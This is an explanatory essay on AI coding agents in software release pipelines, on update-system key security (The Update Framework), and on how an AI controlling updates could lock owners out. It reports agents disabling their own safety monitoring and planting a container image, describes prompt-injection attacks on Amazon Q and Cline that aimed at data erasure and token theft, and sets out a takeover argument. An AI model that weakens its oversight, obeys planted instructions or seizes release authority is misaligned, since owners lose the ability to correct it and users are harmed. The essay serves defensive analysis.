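Claude Mythos 5 had to open its own account before it could publish anything, but many software companies now deliberately include AI agents in their pipelines. How much an agent can change depends on whether it only writes code, can also approve it, or holds the credentials needed to release it.

### How much code agents write

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. An AI company is not typical, and the share elsewhere is lower. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, sampled 1,990 recent proposed changes to public projects on GitHub in December and found an agent's mark on 17.8 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because some agent-written code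 carries no visible mark.

Amplifying's *Claude Code* reports that projects merged (added to their official source) 91.4 per cent of the changes that Anthropic's coding agent proposed over eight weeks in autumn 2026. This figure doesn't show how carefully anybody read the changes, or that the agent could have merged or released them by itself.

### When an AI reviewer's approval counts

People are struggling to read all this code. At Meta, the average change a person submits has more than doubled in length in a year, and each developer submits 51 per cent more changes, so there is roughly three times as much code per developer to review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within a day has fallen.

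Meta's RADAR system had reviewed about 535,000 code changes and merged 331,000 by May 2026. When an AI tool submits a change, fixed rules first exclude certain areas, such as code subject to financial reporting law. A statistical model then estimates the risk that the change will cause an outage, and a language model reads the code. If the change passes, people have a set time to reject it. If no one does, RADAR merges it without human review.

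Other companies have introduced similar systems. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that its AI reviewer, Copilot, can give approvals that count towards the number a project requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit which files it covers. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, now lets an AI reviewer approve its maintainers' changes. PyTorch (2026) planned to limit this to maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the same files. This limit excludes outsiders, but it does not stop someone who has stolen a maintainer's account, because no second person has to review the change.

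Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the web hosting company let an agent approve and merge low-risk changes. In Amplifying's August count of 268 merged changes by agents in public projects, 45.5 per cent had a human reviewer, with large differences between agents. The sample is small, but more than half of these changes were apparently merged without another person reading them.

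The early results look good. Developers later reversed changes that RADAR accepted a third as often as other changes, and the accepted changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR accepts only changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer problems even if its review adds nothing. Vercel offers a better comparison because it looked only at low-risk changes. It reversed none of the 671 that skipped human review and two of the 513 that a human reviewed. Engineers could still ask for a review, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

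These figures also count only faults that somebody noticed. A change containing a backdoor as well hidden as the one in SolarWinds' product would count as a success for months.

### Approval can amount to release

The figures on writing and review do not show how many agents hold signing keys or publishing tokens, and such access cannot be inferred from how much code agents write. But an agent may not need a key to release software. If a pipeline automatically releases whatever reaches the official source, whoever approves a change also decides to release it. At Meta and Vercel, merged changes go on to live services, though Meta first tests them and normally releases them in stages.

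An agent's environment can also hold more authority than its job requires, as LiteLLM's experimental platform did. To find out what an agent could release, owners therefore have to check which credentials it can reach and what happens automatically after a merge.

### Amazon Q: an instruction hidden in an update

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant for the code editor VS Code. On 13 July 2025, someone using the name lkmanka58 added a malicious change to its public source code, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. Amazon's build system held a GitHub token with overly broad permissions. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms that the attacker used this token to make the change, which the pipeline automatically included in version 1.84.0.

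When the extension started, the attacker's code was supposed to call a related Amazon tool, the Q Developer command line, and instruct its AI to erase data. An agent that can manage a user's files can also delete them, so the attacker needed only a written request and a way to deliver it. Amazon's release process let the code through. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* explains that a syntax error in the code made the call fail, which protected users.

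The extension had nearly a million installs, but AWS did not publish how many people had version 1.84.0. The bad release was available for at most ten days before AWS announced the repair on 23 July. After outside researchers reported the change, AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew the release and published version 1.85.0. In its first bulletin, AWS described the change as "attempted" and said it had not affected users. In an update two days later, AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the code and asked users to remove every remaining copy of 1.84.0.

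### Cline: an agent that read strangers' bug reports

In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into text that an AI model will read while working, such as a web page or a bug report, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This is hard to prevent because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Vercel cites research by Carlini and colleagues (2025) in which attacks got past 12 published defences between 71 and 100 per cent of the time.

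Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant, was open to attack through an AI agent for 50 days. Its maintainers set up the agent on 21 December 2025 to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the agent could run commands. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, showed that a stranger could use the agent to get Cline's publishing tokens.

The agent did not have these tokens itself (Willison, 2026), but it shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions, much as TanStack's job for outsiders' proposals shared one with its release job. The nightly job's tokens could also publish the ordinary versions that most people use, so a low-level task was two steps away from Cline's main releases.

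Khan reported the weakness on 1 January and tried several more times to reach Cline. After 39 days without a substantive reply, he published his findings, and Cline removed the agent the same day. It also tried to revoke its publishing tokens but deleted the wrong npm token. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they had Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced everything.

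At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an installation script that added OpenClaw, another AI agent. Rizwan stresses in *Post-mortem* that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the release contained no malicious code. A thief with the same token could have published malicious code instead.

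The release had roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*. It was the current version for about eight hours, until Cline published 2.4.0, marked 2.3.0 as a version to avoid and revoked the correct token. Cline's editor extensions, which have about five million installs, were not affected. Cline then switched to trusted publishing for npm.

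StepSecurity noticed that somebody had published the bad version by hand without a provenance record, while an automated job had published earlier releases with one. A downstream machine that required a provenance record would have rejected the bad version. That check would not have stopped TanStack's attacker, whose packages came from the real release job.

Nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token, as SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes. The bug-report agent is the likely route, because Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February.

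### Can a second AI review the first?

A common rule is that whoever proposes a change may not approve it. GitHub applied a version of this rule to its coding agent while the agent was in preview. According to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, if a project required approvals, they had to come from someone other than the person who had given Copilot the task, because that person was in effect the author.

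Recent changes to Copilot's reviews could weaken this separation. In late August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's coding agent. A few days later, it let Copilot's approvals count toward the number a project requires. The announcement mentions no exception for code that Copilot wrote, so in a project that requires one approval, Copilot might both write a change and approve it.

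The value of a second reviewer depends on how often both reviewers miss the same things. Suppose each misses a share *q* of bad changes, and write ρ for the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is then

q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of flaws and their misses are unrelated, 1 per cent of flaws get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 per cent do, and with a correlation of 1, 10 per cent do, so the second reviewer adds nothing. These values are invented, but the correlation between two copies of one model with similar instructions will probably be near the upper end. A reviewing model from another developer should have less in common with the model that wrote the change, though similar training data may still lead both to miss some of the same flaws.

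An attacker with access to the same model can revise a bad change in private until the model accepts it. The 10 per cent average then no longer matters, because the attacker submits only a change that is likely to pass, and a second copy of the model would probably pass it too. Some attackers already write for AI readers. In *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), Mario Vuksan of the security company ReversingLabs describes a coding agent that added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading project. The package's documentation was more convincing to an AI assistant than to a person.

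A reviewer who reads the author's explanation of a change can also adopt the author's mistake. Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions when it had no access to the model's reasoning. AI reviewers should therefore judge the code before reading the author's explanation. Vercel's risk classifier reads a change's title and description along with the code, but it must quote the code before giving a verdict.

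Requiring a person to approve every agent's change would avoid shared faults between models, but people could not keep up with the volume. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day. At five minutes each, reviewing that many would take about 260 people working full time. People who face such a queue tend to stop reading. Before Vercel introduced its agent, more than half of its human approvals came without a comment, and 18 per cent took less than five minutes. A quick approval of a trivial change may be reasonable, but the record doesn't show whether the reviewer read the change.

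### Changes to oversight need a named person

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that coding agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A change to oversight can therefore look like an ordinary code change. A reviewer who looks only for bugs may find nothing wrong with it, because the program may still run well without the alert or test that was removed.

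Changes to permissions, tests and monitoring should need approval from a particular person responsible for that safeguard. If any of 50 engineers can approve a change, each may assume someone else understands the consequences.

Automatic risk ratings do not reliably identify these changes. Vercel's classifier treats tests as low-risk by default, which makes sense for adding a test but not for removing one that blocks bad releases. It also rates about 8 per cent of security-related changes as low-risk. RADAR's language model counts added tests and added logging as safe. Meta excludes automated tasks with "test" in their names from automatic merging, so that agents do not alter the test system without human involvement.

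A fixed list of protected files is more dependable because it doesn't rely on a model's assessment of the change. Vercel has such a list, and GitHub lets administrators exclude files from Copilot's approval. The list itself must also be protected, or an agent could propose removing a file from it. It will still miss some changes, since an edit to a program can stop it from sending records to a monitor without touching the monitor's own files. Automatic tests can help by checking that alerts still arrive after each change.

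The rule is practical only if it covers few changes. If 1 per cent of 25,000 daily changes each needed 20 minutes from a named person, about ten people could handle them. If the rule covered 10 per cent, it would take more than 100 people, and they would soon approve changes out of habit.

Giving reviewers fewer changes doesn't guarantee that they will review each one carefully. During Vercel's trial, the only rollback that involved an incident came from a change that the classifier had flagged as high-risk and a person had reviewed and approved. Reviewers' workloads fell from 13 changes a week to about five, but they still rubber-stamped 11.9 per cent of high-risk changes, compared with 12.4 per cent before. A named person should therefore have to state what a change does to the safeguard, which is harder to do without reading the change.

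### Keeping release credentials out of reach

The remaining separation is to keep publishing tokens and signing keys outside any environment where an agent works. This is the most reliable separation when reviewers are tired and the volume of changes is large, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. An agent cannot copy a key it cannot reach, however many changes it proposes. Faults shared by two models do not weaken this separation either.

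The environment has to include everything the agent can influence. Cline kept its tokens out of the agent's job but let that job write to a cache that the release job trusted. Khan recommended that release jobs use no caches, since saving a few minutes isn't worth the risk. He also recommended that nightly versions have separate names and tokens that cannot publish the main product.

This separation stops an agent from releasing software directly, but not from hiding something in software that others release. A person could confirm each release, but at a company that releases hundreds of times a day, confirming would become a habit too. Safety would then depend more on staged rollout and the installer's waiting period.

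An agent's good record is weak grounds for relaxing these limits. Meta lets an automated task merge up to 2,000 changes a day once it has a safe history, which Meta judges by checking the past 60 days for incidents and reversals. This is a sensible way to catch unreliable tools, but a patient attacker could pass the check, since Jia Tan behaved well for far longer than 60 days before publishing a backdoor.

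### Where AI makes the pipeline safer

Keeping AI out of the pipeline altogether would also leave flaws unfixed. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software, its Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that the bottleneck for defenders is now fixing flaws rather than finding them. If people had to write and check every fix without AI, many of these flaws would stay open for longer, and attackers can use AI to look for them too.

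AI can also do much of the repair work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. These were reliability errors in Anthropic's own systems, so the case is weaker evidence about security fixes in software that other people maintain.

AI used as an additional reviewer catches mistakes that good engineers miss. Anthropic tested its automatic reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The figure is Anthropic's own and doesn't show how many false alarms engineers would have had to read. An AI reviewer's mistakes do little damage if it can only object to changes, but giving it the power to approve them may let a bad one through.

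Sorting changes by risk seems to help people as well. At Vercel, reviewers now get to large, risky changes in 9 hours instead of 24.7. They raised security concerns on 27.2 per cent of high-risk changes, up from 6.3 per cent. The AI's warnings may have prompted some of these concerns, which would also be a benefit.

This evidence supports letting AI look for flaws, write fixes, raise objections and decide which changes people should read first. It gives some support to automatic approval of trivial changes, such as documentation, provided that they cannot alter the protected files. It offers little reason to give an agent release credentials, because releasing takes far less labour than writing and reviewing. PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) describes a tool that divides the work this way. The tool takes a change that a person has approved, waits for the tests, works out whether a failure is real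 and repairs simple ones, but a person still gives the command to merge. Since the tool can edit the code after it has been approved, that person has to check the edits.

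## The Update Framework: an update system built to survive stolen keys

Keeping release keys away from AI agents makes misuse less likely, but people still lose keys and intruders steal them. The Update Framework (TUF) is a set of rules and file formats for update systems, designed to keep them safe even when a thief has some of their keys. It divides the authority to release software among several keys and lets the owners cancel stolen ones. However, a thief who takes enough keys can use the same mechanism to shut the owners out.

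### When one key was enough

In August 2008, an intruder broke into the server that signed official packages for Fedora. The signing key was stored on that server, protected by a passphrase that staff typed in to sign packages. Fedora sent its users a new key, but in a package signed with the old one, which the intruder might have had. Around the same time, an intruder at Red Hat got the company's system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH. Red Hat believes the key never left its special hardware, but the company still had no secure way to make customers' machines reject those packages.

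In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) drew on both cases to argue that update systems should be ready to lose keys. They treat being able to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key, because a machine checking the signature can't distinguish between the two. By that standard, an AI system that can get its files signed on request has the key, even if it could never copy the key itself.

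The paper also counts an attack as successful if it keeps a machine on an old version without the updater detecting a problem. Such attacks were easy at the time. In *A Look In the Mirror* (2008), Cappos, Samuel and colleagues examined ten popular package managers and found that a malicious mirror could exploit weaknesses in all of them. TUF grew out of this research and out of an updater for Tor, a network for anonymous browsing.

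### Four roles and their keys

A TUF repository holds the software and a few small signed files that describe it. Each signed file belongs to a role, and each role has its own keys.

| Role | What its signed file contains | Where its keys should be |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline |
| Targets | The size and checksum of every file that machines may install | Offline |
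| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline, though some operators automate it |
| Timestamp | The version number of the current snapshot file, usually with its checksum | Online, because a program renews the signature often |

An offline key is stored on a device with no network connection, so somebody has to fetch the device to use the key. The root keys should be used least often. The targets role can also delegate signing, for example by letting one team's keys sign only that team's files.

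A thief who steals only the targets keys can't install anything, because machines accept a new targets file only if the current snapshot lists it, and a new snapshot only if the current timestamp points to it. The thief needs the keys for all three roles. But the timestamp key is on a connected server, often together with the snapshot key, so an intruder there may get both at once and then need only the targets keys. Someone with enough root keys doesn't need the other roles' keys, because they can replace them with new ones.

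### How a machine checks an update

The Update Framework's specification sets out the check in detail. In simplified form, the machine does the following:

1. It notes the time and uses it for every expiry check in this round.
2. It loads the root file that it already trusts, the first of which came with the software. It then asks for the next version, checks it, and repeats this until there is no newer one. It stops if the last one has expired.
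3. It downloads the timestamp file and checks its signatures against the keys in the root file. It also checks that the file has not expired and that its version number is no lower than before.
4. It downloads the snapshot file that the timestamp describes and makes the same checks. It also rejects a snapshot that lists an older version of any targets file than it has seen before.
5. It downloads the targets file, which must have the version number listed in the snapshot, and checks its signatures and expiry date.
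6. It downloads the software, compares its size and checksum with the targets file, and only then hands it to the installer.

The machine never has to trust the server it downloads from. A workload that followed these steps would have rejected the container image that agents planted on OpenAI's package server, because the image's checksum would not have matched the signed one. To pass the check, the agents would have needed signing keys that a package server administrator has no reason to hold.

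### Old versions and missing ones

An attacker who has no keys can still replay an old release that has a valid signature and a known security hole. TUF stops this by having the machine record the highest version number it has accepted for each signed file and refuse anything lower.

Withheld updates are harder to detect. If an attacker answers every request with the same old files, it can look as if the publisher has released nothing new. The timestamp file therefore expires quickly, and the publisher keeps signing a new one even when no software has changed. When the machine has only an expired file, it stops the update process and reports a possible attack. The warning doesn't deliver the missing update, and what happens next depends on the program that uses TUF. If that program only logs the error and nobody reads the log, the attacker can keep withholding updates unnoticed.

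How long an attacker can withhold updates unnoticed depends on which keys the attacker has. A status page for a TUF repository run by the information company Thomson Reuters (2026) lists the expiry dates as of 9 June. An attacker who took control of the download server that day and stole the timestamp key could have kept signing new timestamps for the old snapshot until it expired on 18 June, nine days later. An attacker who also had the snapshot key could have continued until the root file expired on 4 June 2027, almost a year later. Both keys are kept online, so one break-in might have been enough for the longer attack.

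Shorter expiry dates would narrow this gap. Samuel and colleagues still accept root files that last several years, because every use of the root keys exposes them to theft and because machines that have been switched off for a long time need a root file that is still valid. Expiry also relies on the machine's clock, so an attacker who can set the clock back can make an expired file look current.

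A thief with online keys can also sign a file with a very high version number, which makes the owners' later files look old. To recover, the owners replace those keys in the root file, and machines then discard their stored version numbers for the timestamp and snapshot.

### How likely is a thief to get enough keys?

TUF lets the owners require several signatures for a role, a rule known as a threshold. Suppose that a thief has a chance *p* of stealing any one key over some period, independently of the others. The chance that the thief gets at least *t* of *n* keys is

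Σ (from k = t to n) C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* keys out of *n*. If the role needs three of five keys and *p* is 5 per cent, this gives

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The thief's chance is therefore about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single key.

Now add a 2 per cent chance that one cause takes every key at once. The total becomes

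0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.021

That is 2.1 per cent, about 18 times as high. The table compares other thresholds. Its last column shows the chance that the owners lose too many keys to sign anything, assuming a 5 per cent chance of losing each key.

| Signatures needed, out of 5 | Thief gets enough, if keys are independent | The same, with a 2% common cause | Owners lose too many keys |
|---|---|---|---|
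| 1 | 22.6% | 24.2% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 2.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 22.6% |

Requiring a fourth or fifth signature hardly helps when a common cause can expose several keys at once, and it makes the owners much more likely to lock themselves out. Removing the common cause would be better. Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored together offer no more security than one key, and they recommend generating keys with different software in case one program has a flaw. They also think nobody can clearly quantify the chance of theft, so the table is useful for comparing designs but not for predicting how often thefts will succeed.

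An AI system that operates all five keys is an obvious common cause. A less obvious case is five people with separate devices who all approve whatever the same AI agent has prepared. The agent could then meet the threshold without stealing a key. To prevent this, the signers would have to check the file by separate means, at least some of them without the agent's help.

Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, uses the arrangement in the example. Its playbook for signing the root file lists five keyholders, each with one hardware key, and requires three signatures by default. When the project set up its first root, CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) described a plan for the keyholders to meet every four months and sign a new root, partly to find out whether anyone had lost a device.

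### Replacing the root keys

To change the root keys, the owners publish a new root file with the next version number, signed by enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. If version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, version 2 needs two signatures from the old list and three from the new. The old signatures show that the previous holders agreed to the change. Requiring the new keys to sign as well prevents the owners from switching to keys that nobody can use. A machine that has been off for years fetches each version in turn and checks it against the one before.

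Suppose the owners hold keys A to E, any three of which can sign a new root file, and machines trust version 7 of that file. If a thief copies A and B, the owners can use C, D and E to sign version 8, which replaces the stolen keys with new ones. The thief can't sign a rival version with only two keys. At most, a thief who also controls the download server can withhold version 8 until version 7 expires.

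If the thief copies A, B and C, the thief and the owners can each sign a valid version 8. The thief's version might remove all five original keys and list X, Y and Z instead. If a machine receives that version first, it accepts the change, because the file has three valid signatures from the old list and three from the new one. The machine then ignores the owners' version 8, because its next version must be 9. It also rejects any version 9 from the owners, because only X, Y and Z can approve one. Once the thief has also replaced the targets keys, the machine rejects the owners' repaired software too.

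Machines that receive the owners' version 8 first will likewise reject whatever the thief signs with the old keys, so each machine follows whichever side reaches it first. Under the earlier model of how updates spread, with a mean delay of 24 hours, a thief who gets a one-day start through the owners' own server captures 63 per cent of the machines. But a thief who can't answer the machines' requests captures none, so control of the download servers matters almost as much as the keys.

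The thief could also try to avoid notice by issuing a new root file that replaced the root keys but kept the owners' other keys, so that ordinary updates still worked. Unless the owners inspected the root file on their server, they might not discover the change until they next tried to replace a key and machines rejected the replacement.

### Why recovery then needs a separate channel

After such a change, the machine checks every message from the update pipeline against the thief's list of keys, so it rejects any warning, repair or new root file from the owners. Relaxing the check would not help, because the machine would then accept false repairs from anyone. The specification advises the owners to replace the root keys outside the update system and to assume that the attackers have installed malware and taken over the affected machines. It describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible".

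That is a little too pessimistic for computers that people can physically reach. A technician can wipe the disk and install clean software that contains a new root file, though this takes as much labour as CrowdStrike's customers had to put in. A phone app's publisher might be able to send a new version through the phone's app store, which has its own keys. A channel is separate if the machine accepts its contents without checking them with the stolen keys. Fedora's 2008 package came from the rightful owner, but not through a separate channel, because machines checked it with the old key.

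Some hardware deliberately has no such route. *Dasharo TrustRoot Ephemeral Key Incident* (2025) describes how the firmware company 3mdeb published files for two laptop models that were mistakenly signed with a temporary test key. Owners who followed the instructions between 24 October and 5 December 2025 may have burned that key's fingerprint into fuses that can be written only once. Nobody can access the secret half of the test key any more, so the affected laptops can't receive firmware updates by any route. They still work, and no attacker was involved. But an attacker who burned in their own key would leave the owners just as helpless, and could keep issuing updates.

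### Public logs of releases

A thief with enough keys can also sign a special version and send it to only one victim. A public release log makes this harder to hide. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can only add to it. Each entry records a signature on a particular file. A running checksum covers all the entries, so if the operator altered an old one, the checksum would no longer match the one outsiders had saved. Machines can then refuse any release that is not in the log.

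The publisher can watch the log for releases it did not make. If it logs its root files too, it may also spot a thief's version 8. The mailing-list post *Best practices for signature verifcation* (Funk, 2025) quotes the developer Simon Josefsson's view that signatures without such transparency are not effective against practical attacks. A signature check does stop attackers who have no key, so this view is too broad, but it is fairer for an attacker who has one, because without a log the key's owners may never learn that the false release exists.

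The log lets people detect a bad release but does not prevent it. If the publisher checks the log once an hour and machines update with a mean delay of 24 hours, the release may reach 4 per cent of them before anyone looks. A publisher that, like TanStack, didn't watch its own releases would depend on outsiders to read the log.

An entry also records that a release exists, but not what the code will do. Dillinger (2016), in *Secure software update protocol*, discusses a messaging app whose publisher sends everyone the same update, with code that leaks one chosen user's encryption keys. Dillinger argues that the publisher could do this, but would have sent the evidence to every user and could not deny it if caught. Someone would still have to find the code, which is easier in open-source software than in a large program released without its source code.

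The log has its own keys, and machines need a way to verify them. Sigstore's root file protects these keys, so anyone who replaced that file could direct machines to a false log. Outsiders who still followed the real log would have a record of its contents, but the redirected machines would no longer check it.

### Who uses TUF, and how strictly

According to OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026), Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its trusted keys, and npm, PyPI and the server-management system Kubernetes use Sigstore. TUF therefore helps check signatures for a lot of software, even where it doesn't deliver the software itself. Companies that run a private copy of Sigstore also need to distribute trusted keys, on a smaller scale. Petrov (2026) set one up and found it inconvenient to copy the keys to every environment by hand, particularly because they would have to change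 later.

Uptane, a related design for cars, became a published standard in 2019. Package registries have moved more slowly. Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for PyPI in 2010, when PyPI had about 8,000 libraries, and gave each library its own keys so that one developer could not sign another's work. The list of current versions grew to 1.5 megabytes, which machines would have had to download often. According to The Update Framework's history, the Python community accepted a plan to protect PyPI's downloads in February 2020 and live-streamed the creation of the first keys that October.

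An operator can adopt TUF without setting strict signature thresholds. In the Thomson Reuters repository, one signature from one person is enough for both the root and targets roles. FINOS's *Tool release metadata*, a specification for a financial-industry software project, requires at least two root signatures but only one for targets. One targets signature may be reasonable for a small team, but it means that a thief who has the online keys needs only one more key to release malicious software.

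In a draft advisory for manufacturers, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA (2026) recommends practices consistent with TUF and Uptane but does not require either. It says that embedded systems, the small computers inside other equipment, commonly use a simpler design with one root key and one signing key. Some of these devices are also the hardest to reach in person, so a stolen key may do the most lasting harm to the least protected devices.

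### Replacing Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates

Changing a trusted key on machines already in use is hard, as Microsoft has found over the past few years. When a Windows computer starts, Secure Boot checks the signature of the software that loads before Windows, using certificates stored in the computer's firmware. Microsoft issued the original certificates in 2011. Its *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) gives the expiry dates as June 2026 for two of them and 19 October 2026 for a third. Newer certificates from 2023 replace them. The news site Cybersecurity Dive puts the number of affected devices at more than a billion.

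Secure Boot divides authority in layers. The PC's manufacturer holds the platform key and uses it to approve changes to a second set of keys. Anyone who holds one of those keys can approve changes to two lists, one of trusted signers and one of forbidden software. Microsoft holds a second-layer key, so someone who stole it could approve malicious start-up software on a great many PCs. The thief could not use it to replace the manufacturers' platform keys, so the manufacturers could still remove the stolen key. The same division slows legitimate replacement, because Microsoft can't change its own second-layer key without each manufacturer's approval.

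The best figures come from Microsoft's own offices, which have about 500,000 Windows devices. Microsoft's *Keeping the enterprise secure by default* (2026) reports that the certificate update began in 2024 with tests and a pilot on about 35,000 devices, and succeeded on 95 per cent of them. The full rollout started in February 2026. After 70 days, 86 per cent of all devices had the new certificates, and by August 97 per cent did.

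The remaining 3 per cent amounts to about 15,000 devices, including meeting-room systems and virtual machines. Under the earlier model of how updates spread, reaching 86 per cent in 70 days implies a mean delay of about 36 days, which would have left 1 per cent or less by mid-August. Microsoft calls the long tail "the hard part", even though its staff could ask the engineers who wrote Windows for help. If other owners did just as well across a billion devices, 30 million would remain.

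Some PCs may never get the new certificates. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) excludes versions of Windows that no longer receive updates. Microsoft's advice for owners whose updates are blocked (2026) explains that other PCs first need new firmware from a manufacturer that may have stopped supporting the model. The Linux news site LWN reports that at least one manufacturer has lost the secret half of its platform key. That manufacturer can no longer approve changes in the normal way, so somebody has to replace the platform key, which hardly anyone has tried on machines already in use.

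A PC that misses the change still starts and receives ordinary Windows updates, but can't install new protections for the start-up process. Microsoft chose to let these machines gradually become less secure, whereas a machine using TUF with an expired root file stops updating and reports the problem. Microsoft's approach avoids a mass outage but makes the problem easier to ignore.

Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* warns that the certificates machines use to recognise its update servers expire in May and June 2027. A machine that hasn't installed the replacements by then will lose all access to Windows Update. Its owner can still download the missing update by hand from Microsoft's catalogue or deliver it with a management tool. This counts as a separate channel because it works after the machine has stopped accepting the usual servers.

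The Secure Boot key change is imperfect evidence about stolen keys, because it was made easier by the fact that nobody was trying to stop it and the owners still controlled the old keys. An attacker would also be satisfied with most of the machines, while the owners want all of them back, so delays in updating the last few per cent mainly hurt the owners. Other operators allow years for such changes. The internet's address system has used a root signing key since 2010 and first replaced it in 2018. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) allows four years for moving to a new type of key.

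### Harmful updates with the right signatures

TUF can't help when the people or agents entitled to sign approve a harmful update. Samuel and colleagues assume that a project's internal processes are secure and leave them out of scope. ENISA warns that if malicious code enters during the build, as it did at SolarWinds, the remaining steps will publish it and machines will install it.

Extra signatures help only if the signers check the file independently, for example with reproducible builds. If copies of one AI agent write the change, approve it and operate the targets keys, the file will meet the signature threshold the owners set in TUF, even if no person has looked at it.

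The protection against old versions can then hinder recovery. A mirror operator or a national security agency might still have the last good release, with its original signatures, but machines that have accepted the harmful one will reject it. Somebody with current keys has to sign the old software again under a higher version number. If the owners still have enough root keys, they can revoke the agents' keys, authorize new targets keys and re-sign the software within hours. If the agents control the root keys too, the owners will have to fix the machines in person.

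## From a compromised pipeline to lock-in: the argument tested

The Update Framework can't help owners once an AI system controls enough of its root keys, but they can still visit their machines or switch them off. For lock-in, those options would have to fail as well. The argument that they could fail has five premises:

1. An AI system gains the authority to release software to a very large number of machines.
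2. It uses that authority to change who has access to them.
3. Nobody who could act notices until the changes are widespread.
4. The recovery paths depend on the same system.
5. Regaining control then costs more than people can or will pay.

Whether release authority lets an AI system change access is a technical question, because it depends on what an update may do once installed. How hard it is to regain control is mostly an institutional question of who pays, who may give the order and what else stops working. The other premises are both technical and institutional. A company decides whether to give an AI agent a release role, but a software flaw may let the agent take one. Logs and alerts limit what people could notice, while staffing and procedures affect whether anyone acts. Engineers can build a separate recovery path, but somebody has to pay for it in advance.

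The argument needs all five premises, so defenders only have to make one of them false. To use invented figures, if each premise had a 50 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of lock-in would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. But one weakness can make several premises true together. Suppose a single company ran the updates, the monitoring and the login accounts that staff need for repairs. If that raised each of the last three chances to 90 per cent, the chance of lock-in would rise about sixfold, to 18 per cent.

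### Where the argument comes from

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers the longest timescale. It argues that if the world's main powers set up an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do) and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years. People die and institutions drift from their founders' aims, but computers can copy digital information exactly and correct errors by comparing copies.

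An update pipeline does something similar on a small scale when it restores a machine to the approved version of its software. It could restore the wrong list of administrators just as reliably. But the essay assumes an institution that already has overwhelming power, so it supports the claim that lock-in could last, but not that an AI system could cause it by taking over updates.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about how a small group might use AI to seize a state. Anyone attempting this normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI systems doing the same work might not refuse, especially if somebody had trained them to be secretly loyal to one person. Such systems could also pass that loyalty on to the AI systems they help build.

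Research from 2026 focuses more on ordinary companies. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. Under the definition by Carlucci and colleagues, people must be able to constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes before those changes do serious harm. This time limit matters for updates because an order to stop is of little use after the release has reached every machine.

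*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from people's goals instead of the AI system. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a hospital that can't treat patients has lost control of something important even if no AI system has gained it. The definition is too broad for lock-in, since it would include the CrowdStrike outage, but it explains how people could lose control without anyone taking it from them.

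### Could one system reach enough machines?

No single pipeline updates all the world's software. An AI system that took over Debian's archive would not control anyone's iPhone, and a hospital whose Windows computers failed might keep working on tablets. This is a good reason to doubt that one takeover could lock out a whole society.

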